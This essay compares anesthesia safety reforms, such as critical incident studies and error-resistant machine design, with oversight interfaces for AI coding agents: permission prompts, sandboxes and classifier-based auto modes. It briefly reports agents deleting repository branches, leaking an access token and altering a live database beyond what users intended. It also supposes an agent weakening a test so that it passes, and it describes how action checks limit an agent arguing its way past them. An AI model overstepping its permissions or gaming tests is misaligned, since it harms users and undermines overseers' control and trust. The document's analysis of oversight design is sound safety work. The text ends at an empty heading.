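# What anesthesia's safety reforms offer the design of AI agent oversight

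## Two supervision jobs: the anesthetist and the person overseeing an AI agent

Anesthesia uses drugs to make a patient unconscious, or to numb part of the body, so that surgeons can operate. Here, "anesthetist" means the physician or nurse who gives the drugs and monitors the patient. Starting in the 1970s, researchers in the field collected accounts of accidents and near-accidents and looked for features of the equipment, displays and working routines that had led competent people to make mistakes. Their findings changed the machines and how people use them. Deaths from anesthesia also fell, although researchers still dispute by how much and why.

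Overseeing an AI agent is a newer supervision job. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using software tools to take actions, such as editing files, running programs or operating a web browser. Its supervisor is supposed to watch it, approve or correct what it does, and stop it if necessary. The supervisor works through an oversight interface, which is the set of prompts, displays, logs and controls that show what the agent is doing and let a person direct it. Like an anesthetist, the supervisor watches a system that works nearly all the time and has to notice when it doesn't.

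### What an anesthetist does

General anesthesia takes away awareness and also suppresses breathing. *Apnoeic oxygenation by nasal cannula during airway management in children* explains that both the anesthetic drugs and the muscle relaxants often given with them have this second effect. The anesthetist therefore typically puts a tube into the windpipe, connects it to a machine that breathes for the patient, and spends the operation adjusting drugs and gases while watching for trouble. A paralyzed patient cannot gasp or pull at the tube when something goes wrong.

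In *The Challenges of Technological Intensification*, Webster, Stabile and Merry (2009) call this situation "tight coupling," a term from Charles Perrow's work on accidents, meaning that consequences follow actions so closely that a minor slip can quickly become an accident. An awake body tolerates slips fairly well because it regulates itself. Anesthesia suspends several of the body's self-regulating functions or transfers them to equipment, and even the best equipment, in their judgment, is less reliable than a healthy body and needs far more oversight.

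The time an anesthetist has to notice that a patient has stopped breathing can be estimated from how fast oxygen saturation, the share of the blood's hemoglobin that is carrying oxygen, then falls. Danish (2021), in *Preoxygenation and Anesthesia*, reports that patients who had breathed pure oxygen beforehand took six minutes to fall to 90% if they were of normal weight and 2.7 minutes if they were obese. Without that preparation, a healthy adult has less than one minute, according to *Apneic Technique in Laryngotracheal Surgery*, and an eight-year-old has about 28 seconds, according to Danish. These figures describe the start of an anesthetic. In the middle of an operation, the lungs hold whatever mixture the machine has been delivering, so the margin is presumably between those for patients with and without the preparation. Once saturation drops below 88–90%, it falls faster and, according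 to *Nasal Cannula Apneic Oxygenation Prevents Desaturation During Endotracheal Intubation*, can pass below 70% within seconds, a level that puts the patient at risk of brain injury and death.

The monitoring rules of the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) reflect these margins. OpenAnesthesia's *ASA Standards for Basic Anesthetic Monitoring*, a summary from a teaching site, sets out the minimum. A qualified person stays in the room throughout. Blood pressure and heart rate need a reading at least every five minutes, which would be far too slow for a failure of breathing, so oxygenation has a continuous monitor with an audible tone and an alarm. The society's original text gave the reason for the rule about presence: as APSF's *American Society of Anesthesiologists Standards for Basic Intra-Operative Monitoring* records, it was the "rapid changes in patient status during anesthesia".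 (APSF is the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation.)

### The anesthetic machine, and two ways it can kill

OpenAnesthesia's *Anesthesia Machines* describes the machine in the order that gas flows through it. Oxygen, air and nitrous oxide (an anesthetic gas) arrive through pipes in the hospital wall. Cylinders on the machine serve as a backup, but only if someone has opened the valve. The anesthetist uses flow controls to set how much of each gas the patient gets, and a vaporizer turns liquid anesthetic into vapor and adds a measured dose. The mixture then enters the breathing circuit, a loop of tubing with one-way valves. One limb carries gas to the patient and the other carries exhaled gas back, and an absorber removes the carbon dioxide so the patient can rebreathe the rest. A ventilator pushes gas around the loop when the patient cannot. Monitors measure airway pressure, the volume of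 each breath and the concentration of gases, and alarms sound when a reading leaves its permitted range.

Push-fit joints connect the plastic tubing in an anesthetic breathing circuit. If a joint comes apart, the ventilator can keep cycling and pump its gas into the room. *A new ventilation failure alarm*, a 1980 technical note, called disconnection "a very common hazard" and cited a 1978 study that had found it the most frequent single cause of anesthetic incidents. The note warned that, with a mechanical ventilator, disconnection threatens life unless someone recognizes it promptly.

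APSF's *Turn Your Alarms On* recounts the case of a healthy 23-year-old man having a hernia repair. It was the first operation of its type at that hospital, which had decided to film it. The patient was paralyzed and on a ventilator. His anesthesiologist left the head of the bed to watch the operation on the video monitors and chat with the film crew, and returned to find him in cardiac arrest. The breathing circuit had disconnected out of sight under the surgical drapes. Every alarm on the machine was flashing, but someone had apparently silenced them. The man survived with severe, permanent brain damage.

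A wrong gas is even harder to notice, because everything is connected and flowing. In 2015 contractors installed a new oxygen outlet in an operating theatre at Bankstown-Lidcombe Hospital in Sydney. It supplied a resuscitation unit for newborns rather than an anesthetic machine, but the hazard is the same. NSW Health's *Bankstown-Lidcombe Hospital Medical Gases Incident* (2016) reports that nobody needed the outlet for almost a year, and that staff then used it on two babies within weeks of each other. One suffered serious harm and the other died. The outlet was labeled "oxygen" but delivered nitrous oxide, with an oxygen concentration of 0.6%. Staff who gave a failing baby more "oxygen" would have been giving it more of the gas that was suffocating it. The state's final report, covered in SBS's *'Tragic errors' in fatal baby gas mix-up*, blamed wrongly installed pipes and flawed testing.

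### How an AI agent works, and where a person can step in

An AI agent is built around a language model, which takes in text and produces text. The model cannot change anything on a computer by itself, so a surrounding program, the harness, provides tools for reading and editing files, running commands and fetching web pages. After the user states a goal, the model produces a tool call, a request to use one of these tools in a particular way. The harness carries out the call and adds the result to the record of the session, which the model uses to produce its next call. *Agent loop*, from the AI company Anthropic, describes this cycle in Claude Code, the company's programming agent, as repeating until the task is complete, when the model returns an answer instead of another tool call. A single request can lead to dozens of actions. The agent may write a plan first, but any result can change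 it.

Agents of this kind cause harm in ordinary ways. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's incident log: one agent deleted branches from a shared code repository after misreading an instruction, another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and another tried to restructure a live database. Anthropic attributes all three to the model taking more initiative than the user intended.

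A person can supervise an agent before, during or after a run. Only supervision beforehand, by setting limits, requires no vigilance. Codex, OpenAI's counterpart to Claude Code, normally runs on a user's machine inside a sandbox, a restriction enforced by the operating system. By default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands inside the sandbox have no network access and can write only to the current project and temporary folders. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes an additional limit for the company's own staff, a list of permitted network destinations. Limits that exist only as instructions are weaker. A user can tell Claude Code "don't push" (don't send changes to the shared repository), but the program compresses long conversations into summaries, which may omit the instruction. For a hard guarantee, Anthropic's *Permission modes* recommends a deny rule,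 which blocks the action in every mode.

During the run, a supervisor can approve or refuse individual actions, type a correction for the agent to pick up between steps, or press a key to stop it. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* explains that the program also saves every message, tool call and result to a file for review afterwards, and copies each file before editing it so that the user can restore the earlier version. These file snapshots can't restore a remote database or recall a deployment, so reviewing those actions afterwards is too late.

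### One coding session

Anthropic's example of an ordinary session is the request "fix the failing tests". Tests are small programs that check whether the software behaves as intended. In Manual mode, the harness shows the supervisor a permission prompt, which is a request to approve one action before the agent takes it. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in the supervisor's place.

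| What the agent does | Manual mode | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the tests to see which fail | Permission prompt | No prompt; the classifier reviews the command |
| Reads the error messages | No prompt | No prompt |
| Finds and reads the relevant source files | No prompt | No prompt and no classifier review |
| Edits the files | Permission prompt | No prompt and no classifier review inside the project folder |
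| Runs the tests again | Permission prompt | No prompt; the classifier reviews the command |

A supervisor can remove some of the Manual prompts by approving routine commands in advance, such as the one that runs the tests. In auto mode, if the classifier blocks nothing, the supervisor makes no decisions between typing the request and receiving the result. The agent then hands back what Anthropic's *Loop engineering* calls "something it believes works", and the supervisor has to check it.

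If the agent got the tests to pass by weakening one of them, the final run would look the same as after a real repair. A supervisor in Manual mode would have had one chance to catch the change, at the prompt for that edit. In auto mode, the supervisor could find it only by opening the diff, the line-by-line list of what changed.

### The oversight interfaces in use in late 2026

Permission prompts remain common, but products show them at different points. Claude Code in Manual mode shows one before nearly every edit or command. Codex lets the agent work freely inside the sandbox and asks for permission before it acts outside. Prompts also appear in products outside programming. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes a card that names the app and the proposed action, with buttons to deny it or allow it once. Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome permissions guide* describes a mode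 in which a browser agent pauses before each action.

With plan approval, the user makes a single, larger decision. The agent explores the project and writes a proposal, and in most sessions the harness blocks edits to the source until the user accepts it. In Claude Code, Shift+Tab normally switches between permission modes, but it approves the plan if pressed while the plan is waiting for approval. This change in function would interest anyone who has studied the layout of anesthetic machines.

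The largest change of 2026 is the spread of automated action checks, in which a model or rule allows or blocks actions in place of a permission prompt. Anthropic launched auto mode on 24 March and made it generally available on 10 July, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). It is now the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code. The company's stated reason was approval fatigue, in which people become less attentive as they answer many prompts; users were accepting 93% of them. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar feature that sends requests to cross the sandbox boundary to a separate reviewer agent. The feature is optional, and OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions guide, recommends starting most tasks with a human approver.

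Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about what the checker should see. Anthropic omits the agent's prose from its classifier requests, so that the agent cannot argue its way past the check, and omits tool results because they may contain hostile instructions. OpenAI's reviewer sees the agent's visible messages and the tool results, but not its hidden reasoning. Both products limit repeated refusals. Claude Code goes back to prompting the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in all, and Codex interrupts its agent after three in a row or ten in the last fifty reviews. Neither company presents its check as a guarantee. Snowflake's *Permission modes*, which covers the data company's own coding agent, states more bluntly that the agent's automatic mode "isn't a security boundary".

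Users can also turn most of this off. Claude Code has a mode that bypasses nearly all prompts and checks, and OpenAI offers a "Full access" setting, with a warning that it can lead to data loss and leaks. Organizations can export detailed logs from Codex that show who or what approved each action, but OpenAI leaves that export off by default.

None of these products has an equivalent of the ASA's rule about presence. People start agents and walk away, and in some runs the agent has nobody to ask. When Claude Code's classifier reaches its limit of refusals in an unattended run with no way to prompt a person, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent continues the task. Anesthesia kept a person in the room and then spent decades supporting that person with incident analysis, redesigned controls and displays, built-in safeguards, checklists, drills and better alarms. Which of those methods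 work for supervising AI agents, and what is the evidence?

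## Human error, equipment failure and errors that design invites

To choose a remedy, an investigator has to distinguish between human error, equipment failure and errors that design invites, which accident reports often conflate. Telling the anesthetist to be more careful won't fix a sticking valve, which needs a repair, or a knob that people keep bumping, which needs a guard.

An equipment failure occurs when a device does not work as built. A human error is an action or omission that departs from what the person meant to do or from accepted practice. A design-induced error is a human error that a device makes likely or hard to notice, even though the device is working as built. Finding that someone made an error therefore does not settle whether the design contributed.

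The word "likely" matters in that definition because a bad design rarely forces a mistake. Murff, Gosbee and Bates explain in *Human Factors and Medical Devices*, a chapter of a US government review, that misuse becomes more likely when a device violates the principles researchers have worked out for making devices people can use well. Most people using a bad design will still avoid mistakes on most days, so one accident seldom proves that the design was at fault. The evidence is better when many competent people make the same mistake with one design and fewer make it with another.

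### A sleeve, two syringes and a valve

Suppose an anesthetist leans across the machine and a sleeve turns down the oxygen. The equipment has not failed, since the knob turned when pushed. The anesthetist did not mean to change the flow, so this is a human error. In Massachusetts General Hospital's *Pioneering Patient Safety in Anesthesia* (2022), the engineer Jeffrey Cooper recalls "inadvertent changes in gas flow" as among the frequent errors from his research. If the knob sticks out where people lean and turns at a light touch, the design induced the error, since anyone in the department could have made it.

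Syringe errors are harder to classify. When two syringes of the same size lie side by side on a tray, an anesthetist may inject the wrong drug. Cooper (1992), in *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*, reports on an Australian project that had analyzed 1,500 incidents. The wrong drug was involved in 6% of them, and in most of those cases it came from a correctly labeled syringe. That finding is consistent with carelessness, but also with correct labels that look too much alike to someone in a hurry. To tell the two explanations apart, somebody would have to change the labels and count the errors again.

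A sticking valve is plainly an equipment failure, but it can be hard to find. Duffner Engineering's *Anesthesia Machine*, a firm's account of its own investigation, describes a patient whose oxygen level was dropping. The staff squeezed the bag by hand to force oxygen into the lungs, a reasonable response to many causes of low oxygen. They did not know that the valve that releases excess gas had stuck, so the patient could not breathe out through the circuit. The valve also opened from time to time, which confused their attempts to find the fault. Investigators missed it twice, and the firm identified it more than two years after the accident. If the case had been closed earlier, the machine would have seemed sound and the failure to ventilate the patient would have looked like the staff's error.

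These distinctions are useful mainly because they point to remedies. *An analysis of major errors and equipment failures in anesthesia management* (Cooper, Newbower and Kitz, 1984) draws on more than 1,000 incidents collected from 139 interviews. It suggests classifying incidents by the strategy that would prevent them instead of by their outcome. The bumped knob would then be grouped with other errors that a guard could prevent, whether or not it harmed the patient.

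### What the review committees asked

In earlier studies of anesthetic safety, a committee of experienced anesthetists read the record of each death and decided whether the anesthetist had made a mistake. This could identify bad practice, but it showed little about how mistakes happened. *Looking Back on the Anesthesia Critical Incident Studies* quotes Cooper's 1978 observation that no earlier study had "focused on the process of error" regardless of the final outcome.

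Arthur Keats, a heart-surgery anesthesiologist in Texas, raised a different objection in a 1978 lecture, published as Keats (1979), *What Do We Know about Anesthetic Mortality?* He argued that such studies found error because they considered no other cause. For example, physicians did not recognize malignant hyperthermia, an inherited and sometimes fatal reaction to certain anesthetic drugs, as a distinct condition until 1960. A committee reviewing a death from it in 1950 could not have identified the cause, but if it asked only what the anesthetist had done wrong, it would probably have found some error.

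APSF's *Risk Modification in Anesthesiology* repeats Keats's point that an unknown number of deaths come from the patient's disease, an unusual reaction or other factors. It also quotes two physicians, Tinker and Roberts, who thought the belief that every bad outcome implies a mistake came from the specialty's own "self-deprecatory thinking". They also thought lawyers had profited from that belief.

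Keats was defending anesthetists who had made no error, so his argument does not cover the one who erred when a sleeve turned down the oxygen. L. L. Blum's 1971 letter to the journal *Anesthesiology*, "Equipment Design and 'Human' Limitations", was an early statement of the alternative for such cases. Blum treated the limits of human performance as something equipment designers should allow for, whereas the committees had treated lapses as personal failings.

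A Toronto hospital was already doing this with its gas controls. In March of the same year, Calverley reported in *A Safety Feature for Anaesthetic Machines* that manufacturers put the oxygen control in different places and that anesthetists were "in constant danger of turning up the wrong gas". This mistake happened most often during resuscitation or on an unfamiliar machine. Some manufacturers were moving the oxygen control because, in certain positions, a broken flow tube could leak oxygen before it reached the patient. One company objected that thousands of anesthetists reached left for oxygen by habit, sometimes without looking. Moving the control to protect against equipment failure could therefore create a new design-induced error.

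Calverley's answer was an oxygen knob that people could recognize by touch. Half the department's staff could not confidently tell small round, hexagonal and octagonal knobs apart, so the hospital fitted short metal spokes around the oxygen knob's rim. It altered 43 machines from seven manufacturers for less than $1.05 each. After two months, all the anesthetists liked the change. Nobody counted wrong-gas errors before and after, so the trial showed that the knob was usable but not that it prevented accidents.

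Cooper recalls that his team began with similar aims, collecting data on faults in order to design technology that would reduce errors, and then found "something deeper". The 1978 study attributed 82% of incidents to human error and 14% to equipment failure. These figures seem to support the old committees, and the researchers accepted that people make mistakes, but they also examined the circumstances of each error, such as the layout of the equipment, the person's experience with it, or poor communication with colleagues. *Operating at the Sharp End* (Cook and Woods, 1994) later made the same principle explicit, calling error a symptom that should prompt a deeper investigation.

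### Judging care when the ending is known

According to Cook and Woods, people who attribute an incident to human error are claiming that someone's performance just before it was clearly flawed and that the flaw led directly to the outcome. People nearly always make this judgment when they already know the outcome.

Knowing how a case ended distorts a reviewer's judgment in two ways. Hindsight bias makes the outcome seem easier to foresee than it was. Outcome bias leads the reviewer to judge a decision by its result instead of by what the person knew when making it. For example, an anesthetist who sees a falling oxygen reading might suspect a loose sensor and check that first. If the sensor is loose, nobody thinks about the decision again, but if the breathing circuit has disconnected, a reviewer may see the same few seconds as inexcusable delay.

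Baron and Hershey (1988) demonstrated outcome bias with descriptions of medical decisions and gambles. Participants rated the thinking behind a decision as better when the decision had turned out well, although they understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had. Those who were asked said that outcomes should not count, but outcomes still affected their ratings. In *The New Look at Error, Safety, and Failure*, a primer, Woods and Cook (1999) report that the bias persists even in people who have been told about it beforehand. They use "hindsight bias" to cover outcome bias as well.

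Anesthesiologists were no exception. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) took 21 cases of injury under anesthesia and wrote an alternate version of each, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They randomly divided the versions into two sets so that each reviewer saw only one version of a case. The 112 reviewers, all practicing anesthesiologists, did not know the purpose of the study. They rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge.

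Changing the injury from temporary to permanent cut the proportion of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the reverse change raised it by 28 points. In 15 of the 21 pairs, reviewers rated the care more harshly when the outcome was worse, and the difference was statistically significant. The other six pairs showed no significant effect, so knowing the outcome did not outweigh everything else in the file. One could also argue that a reviewer may reasonably take a permanent injury as a hint that the care was worse than the file shows. That is a poor explanation for the bias in general, because Baron and Hershey's participants knew that nothing relevant was missing.

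Some evidence supports the committees. In *Peer reviewer agreement for major anesthetic mishaps* (1988), 42 anesthesiologists reviewed 48 reports and agreed more than chance would predict on whether human error was present. But reviewers who share a bias will also agree with each other. At the meeting that Cooper reported on in 1992, Frederick Cheney, one of Caplan's coauthors, said that agreement about the quality of care was fair to good for permanent injuries and only slight for temporary ones. The shared tendency to condemn care after a bad outcome could explain the higher agreement on permanent injuries. John Lunn, speaking for the United Kingdom's inquiry into deaths after surgery, said the inquiry had stopped looking for the "causes" of anesthetic deaths because reviewers' judgments varied too much.

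### The first story and the second story

In *A Tale of Two Stories*, Cook, Woods and Miller (1998) named two kinds of account that people give after an accident. The first story is short and has a culprit, usually whoever was closest to the outcome and could have acted differently. Investigators stop once they have found that person. The second story describes how the work normally succeeds, what weaknesses people were coping with and why their usual defenses failed this time.

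Their best-known example is a Florida surgeon who amputated the wrong leg. In the first story, the surgeon was careless, and the state revoked his license to "send a message". A second story would start from the fact that legs come in pairs, which makes operating on the wrong side a well-known risk. Hospitals have several defenses against it, and all of them failed or were missing that day. The useful question is why the hospital could not keep them working.

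Cook, Woods and Miller could not answer that question because the published accounts contained too little detail. They drew their second stories from less famous problems that researchers had studied closely, including operating-room incidents with computerized drug pumps. A second story takes far more work than a first one, and someone has to collect the evidence before it disappears.

### An agent deletes data after someone clicks "approve"

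Suppose a supervisor asks an AI agent to clear out old test data. The agent requests permission to run a command, the supervisor clicks "approve", and the command deletes live customer records. The log contains the supervisor's name, a time and the word "approved", which is enough for a complete first story, in which the supervisor made an error.

The same log entry could fit any of the three categories. "Product defect" here means software that does not work as designed, the equivalent of an equipment failure. The law uses the term more broadly.

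| What the investigation finds | Category | Remedy to try first |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt clearly named the live database and the number of records. The supervisor had seen few prompts that day and approved it without reading. | Supervisor's error | Training, or a second approver for large deletions |
| The prompt named the test database, but the harness ran the command on the live one. | Product defect | Repair the harness |
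| The prompt showed only the name of a cleanup script, with no sign of what it would delete. | Design-induced error | Show what will be deleted, and where |
| The prompt was accurate but looked exactly like dozens of harmless ones before it. | Probably a design-induced error | Ask less often, and make deletions look different |

Claude Code's Shift+Tab shortcut both changes modes and approves plans, which creates a risk similar to the sleeve on the knob. Someone who presses it to change modes just as a plan appears approves the plan by accident, even though the software is working as intended.

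The agent's own mistake complicates the comparison. An engineer can check a valve against its specification to see whether it has failed, but a language model's behavior comes from training, and no document lists the correct action for every request. There may be no clear answer to whether an agent that confuses test data with live data is "not working as built". The categories are much better at explaining why the approval step failed to stop the deletion than why the agent proposed it, because the approval prompt has a definite purpose, which is to let a person catch a bad proposal. A prompt that hides the problem has failed at that purpose, even though the agent also made a mistake.

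To tell a supervisor's own error from one the design induced, an investigator needs to know what was on the screen and what the supervisor had been doing for the previous hour. The investigator could then borrow from Caplan's experiment and show the same session to other competent supervisors, stopping at the prompt so that they don't see the deletion. If most of them approve, replacing the original supervisor will not prevent a repeat, but if nearly all refuse, the case against that supervisor is stronger. The test's weakness is that people who know they are in a study read prompts more carefully than people trying to finish their work, so a high approval rate would be more informative than a low one.

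*The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM on lessons from aviation, warns that people take most of the blame when poorly designed automated systems go wrong. It also calls for a clear hierarchy in which the human is in charge and accountable. Those positions are compatible only if the person in charge can see what they are approving. A supervisor shown only the script name in the table is accountable for the approval but can't see what the script would do.

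### Can blaming the design excuse carelessness?

After some accidents, looking for design faults can look like making excuses. A better knob would not have kept the anesthesiologist from leaving a paralyzed patient to chat with a film crew, while someone had apparently silenced the alarms. The wrong-leg case raises a similar doubt, because Cook, Woods and Miller mention in a note that, according to later reports, the same surgeon had been involved in an operation on the wrong patient. They see "glimmers" of a second story there too, but a hospital that looked only at its procedures could miss an unusually dangerous surgeon.

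An error that design invites is still an error. Whether someone deserves blame is a separate question from what would prevent the next accident, so investigators can find a person at fault and still recommend a safeguard. A hospital can discipline the anesthesiologist who wandered off and also ask why anyone could silence every alarm on the machine.

Carelessness also explains fewer incidents than people assume. According to APSF's *Accident Analysis Points Way to Greater Safety*, at least a third of the incidents Cooper's group studied involved mental errors by people who were adequately vigilant. Telling them to pay attention would not have prevented their errors. Lapses of vigilance may still have played a part in as many as two-thirds of incidents, so the figure doesn't justify dropping personal standards. But those lapses may have causes of their own, such as a tiring routine, which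 an employer can change more easily than human nature.

Woods and Cook go further and argue that blame conflicts with learning, because people who expect punishment keep quiet about the weaknesses they know of. They want new forms of accountability that keep people sharing information, though their primer does not describe these or measure how much information blame suppresses. The mechanism is plausible, and it matters for overseeing agents because a supervisor who nearly approved a disastrous command may be the only person who knows about the near miss.

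The objection is strongest when people blame a design on the basis of a single accident. Hindsight affects judgments of designers as much as judgments of anesthetists. Once a sleeve has turned down the oxygen, the missing guard looks obvious, and almost any mistake seems preventable by some feature that nobody had thought of. A fair case against a design needs evidence from outside the accident, such as the same slip by several people or a lower error rate with a different layout. Calverley had accounts from experienced anesthetists who remembered similar mix-ups, but no evidence that a different layout lowered the error rate.

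## How critical incident analysis works, and how to apply it to agents

Calverley's redesigned oxygen knob started from anesthetists' memories of turning up the wrong gas. Critical incident analysis studies such memories systematically. An interviewer asks many people about specific events, records the same kinds of details from each account, and looks for details that recur.

The technique began in the Second World War, when psychologists in the US Army Air Forces used an early form of it to select aircrew. Flanagan (1954) set it out for general use in *The critical incident technique*. Flanagan called an incident critical if it was pivotal, whether its effect was good or bad, so a pilot's clever recovery would have counted as well as a crash.

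Cooper learned of critical incident analysis in 1973 at a NATO-sponsored conference, where he was presenting a paper on anesthetic machine design. He recalls in an interview with Mass General (2022) that someone there suggested using it to study errors in the operating room. His group kept only incidents with potentially bad consequences and counted equipment breakdowns as well as human actions. In this narrower sense, a critical incident is an error or failure that harmed a patient, or could have if nobody had caught it in time. A near miss is a critical incident that someone caught or that happened to cause no harm.

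### The 1978 study

Cooper's group published its first results as *Preventable anesthesia mishaps* (1978). The researchers held 47 interviews with staff and trainee anesthesiologists at one urban teaching hospital, asking open-ended questions about things that had gone wrong. Each interview produced 2 to 27 such occurrences.

The team then counted an occurrence only if it was preventable, meaning that the anesthetist had clearly departed from accepted practice or that a piece of equipment had stopped working normally. They left out doubtful cases. They coded the remaining 359 incidents under 23 categories of detail and used a computer to search for patterns. The incidents ranged in severity from a faulty instrument to a disconnection that killed the patient.

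These were the ten most frequent incidents, in order:

| Incident | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Breathing-circuit disconnection | A joint in the tubing comes apart |
| Inadvertent change in gas flow | Someone moves a flow control without meaning to |
| Syringe swap | Someone injects from the wrong syringe |
| Gas supply problem | A gas stops reaching the machine as it should |
| Intravenous disconnection | The line into the patient's vein comes apart |
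| Laryngoscope malfunction | The lighted blade for seeing into the throat fails |
| Premature extubation | The breathing tube comes out too soon |
| Breathing-circuit connection error | Someone joins the tubing wrongly |
| Hypovolemia | The patient has too little blood or fluid in circulation |
| Movement of the airway device | The tube in the windpipe shifts |

The filter was a major reason the study classed 82% of incidents as human error and 14% as overt equipment failure, with only 16 incidents in neither group. It admitted an incident only if the anesthetist had made an error or equipment had broken down. Even if many people had bumped a badly placed knob, the study could record those incidents only as human error, because the knob itself worked.

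The researchers judged equipment design "indictable" in many categories of human error, based on the other details they had coded. Inexperience, unfamiliarity with the equipment or the operation, poor communication, haste and distraction were also common.

A single hospital provided limited evidence. The paper mentions early results from a second one, which were similar except on relief, when one anesthetist takes over from another during an operation. At the second hospital, changes of anesthetist had caused as many incidents as they had uncovered. The researchers suspected that the two hospitals handed cases over differently, and concluded that relief might be good practice only when the handover was careful. If they had studied only one hospital, they might have recommended relief without mentioning the handover.

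### Larger collections in Boston and Australia

For the 1984 extension, Cooper and colleagues collected 1,089 incidents from four hospitals and included nurse-anesthetists. Seventy of the incidents had led to substantive harm, and equipment failure accounted for only 4% of those, or about three cases. They also proposed ten strategies for preventing or detecting incidents. These strategies made the suggestion to group incidents by remedy instead of outcome practical, since a department could see how many of its incidents each one might have stopped.

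The Australian Incident Monitoring Study used a form instead of an interviewer. Webb, Currie and colleagues report in *The Australian incident monitoring study* that 90 hospitals and practices joined. Anesthetists could anonymously and voluntarily report any unintended event that reduced, or could have reduced, a patient's margin of safety. They did not have to decide whether it was preventable or whether anyone had made an error. The form had space for a description of the event, followed by structured questions about the patient, the anesthetist, the operation and the circumstances.

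The Australian reports, collected without Cooper's filter, gave different proportions. Wald and Shojania report in *Incident Reporting*, a chapter of a US government review, that 90% of the first 2,000 reports identified a system failure and 79% a human failure, so at least 69% identified both. In *Human Failure*, Williamson, Webb and colleagues also searched the reporters' suggestions for prevention and found elements of human error in 83%, almost exactly Cooper's figure. Webb, Russell and colleagues report in *Equipment failure* that "pure" equipment failure made up 9%.

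The Australian figures suggest a better interpretation of the 82%. In both collections, somebody made an error in roughly four out of five incidents, but something else could also have gone wrong in most of those same incidents.

### What near misses show that deaths do not

About 2% of the 2,000 Australian reports involved a death, and 44% of the events had a negligible effect on the patient. A committee that reviewed only deaths would have seen about 40 of the reports.

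*The “wrong drug” problem in anaesthesia*, by Currie, Mackay and colleagues, reports 144 incidents in which someone gave the wrong drug or nearly did. The wrong drug reached the patient in 58% of the mix-ups involving an ampoule, the small sealed container a drug comes in, and in 93% of those involving a syringe. So people often catch the mistake while they are still handling the ampoule, but rarely once the drug is in a syringe. A file of deaths could not show this difference, because it would contain only the mistakes that nobody caught.

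Near misses are also the main evidence about recovery. *From the Literature* (Maxwell, DeAnda and Gaba, 1987) describes accidents as a progression in which a simple incident, such as a loose fitting, becomes a critical incident and then, if nobody detects and corrects it, an accident. Simple incidents are common, so a patient's safety often depends on how well the anesthetist recovers from them.

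Wald and Shojania add some practical reasons to study near misses. These happen 3 to 300 times as often as injuries, so a department can learn from them without waiting for someone to get hurt. People also feel less guilty about reporting them and run little legal risk, and hindsight bias is weaker.

Near misses are a good guide to deaths only if both have similar causes, and Cooper's data give some reason to doubt that they do. Equipment failures made up 14% of all incidents in the 1978 study but only 4% of the harmful ones in the 1984 study. That 4% is three cases out of seventy, too few to prove much, and the two studies drew on different groups of hospitals. Still, anesthetists may be better at preventing harm from an obvious equipment failure than from a mistake they haven't noticed. If so, a department that ranked its problems by frequency alone would give too much priority to equipment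 failures. It would also need data on the rarer harmful cases to decide how much weight to give each type of incident.

### What the method cannot establish

Critical incident studies have no denominator, so they can't measure how often incidents occur. Cooper's group treated the incidents from each interview as an unknown fraction of those the person had experienced, and said only relative frequencies were worth discussing. Even those are unreliable, since disconnections may have topped the list just because they are easier to remember than a patient who slowly lost fluid.

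The missing denominator also makes trends hard to interpret. If a hospital's reports double, its anesthetists may be having twice as many incidents or may have become more willing to admit them. Wald and Shojania warn that a rising rate does not necessarily mean an unsafe organization.

Another weakness of critical incident analysis is its reliance on memory, which *Critical Incidents, Anesthesia Safety And Record Keeping* (Cooper, 2000) calls "incomplete and often inaccurate". Cooper had built his reputation on research that used people's recollections. He had also spent twenty years investigating individual accidents, often without the information he needed to explain them. He wanted operating rooms to have automatic recorders, like the flight recorders in aircraft. Colleagues worried that such records would be used against them in court, but he thought the records would more often help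 the clinician's defense.

Incident analysis also depends on people's willingness to report. Wald and Shojania cite one study in which ordinary hospital reporting picked up 6% of injuries caused by drugs, and another in which only 1.5% of all adverse events led to a report. In a third study, researchers asked physicians directly, and of 168 events, only one appeared both in their answers and in the hospital's reporting system. Asking junior doctors every morning raised the number of reports, but it dropped quickly once the asking stopped. In *Safety and the Study of Anesthesia Incidents*, Williamson, who coordinated the Australian study, observes that colleagues who claimed to have no incidents were quite often the ones who most needed to report.

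Wald and Shojania found no study showing that incident reporting improves patient outcomes, and doubted that anyone would ever produce robust evidence that it does. This doesn't count heavily against the method, because it only produces hypotheses about what to fix. Someone then has to make the fix and measure the result separately. A hospital shouldn't expect to become safer by collecting reports unless it also makes changes.

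### Why people report anyway

The body that accredits US hospitals had a database of serious events, which collected 1,152 cases in six years from several thousand hospitals. Three-quarters were deaths and none were near misses. The Australian anesthetists sent in 2,000 reports from 90 sites over a similar period. Those sites had volunteered, and anesthetists already cared more about safety than most doctors did, so we can't attribute the whole gap to anonymity. But the Australian reports do show that people will report their own errors in large numbers under the right conditions.

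According to Wald and Shojania, successful reporting systems in other industries give reporters confidentiality and some immunity from punishment. In these systems, an outside body collates the reports, so managers never handle them, and reporters hear back quickly. Aviation's national near-miss reporting system was receiving about 30,000 reports a year.

The Australians had to build much of this themselves. When Williamson wrote, four of the seven states he counted had laws protecting the confidentiality of voluntary reports to committees on anesthetic deaths and injuries, and the organizers were seeking federal protection for the new study. They spent months simplifying the form because busy colleagues' first response was "Not more paperwork!" At each site, a local representative presented the anonymous results at regular meetings. Williamson thought these meetings built trust because junior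 staff learned that senior colleagues made the same mistakes they did.

When reports are anonymous, no one can ask the reporter follow-up questions, whereas Cooper's interviewers could ask what the anesthetist had been looking at just before the mistake.

### What agent incident collections record

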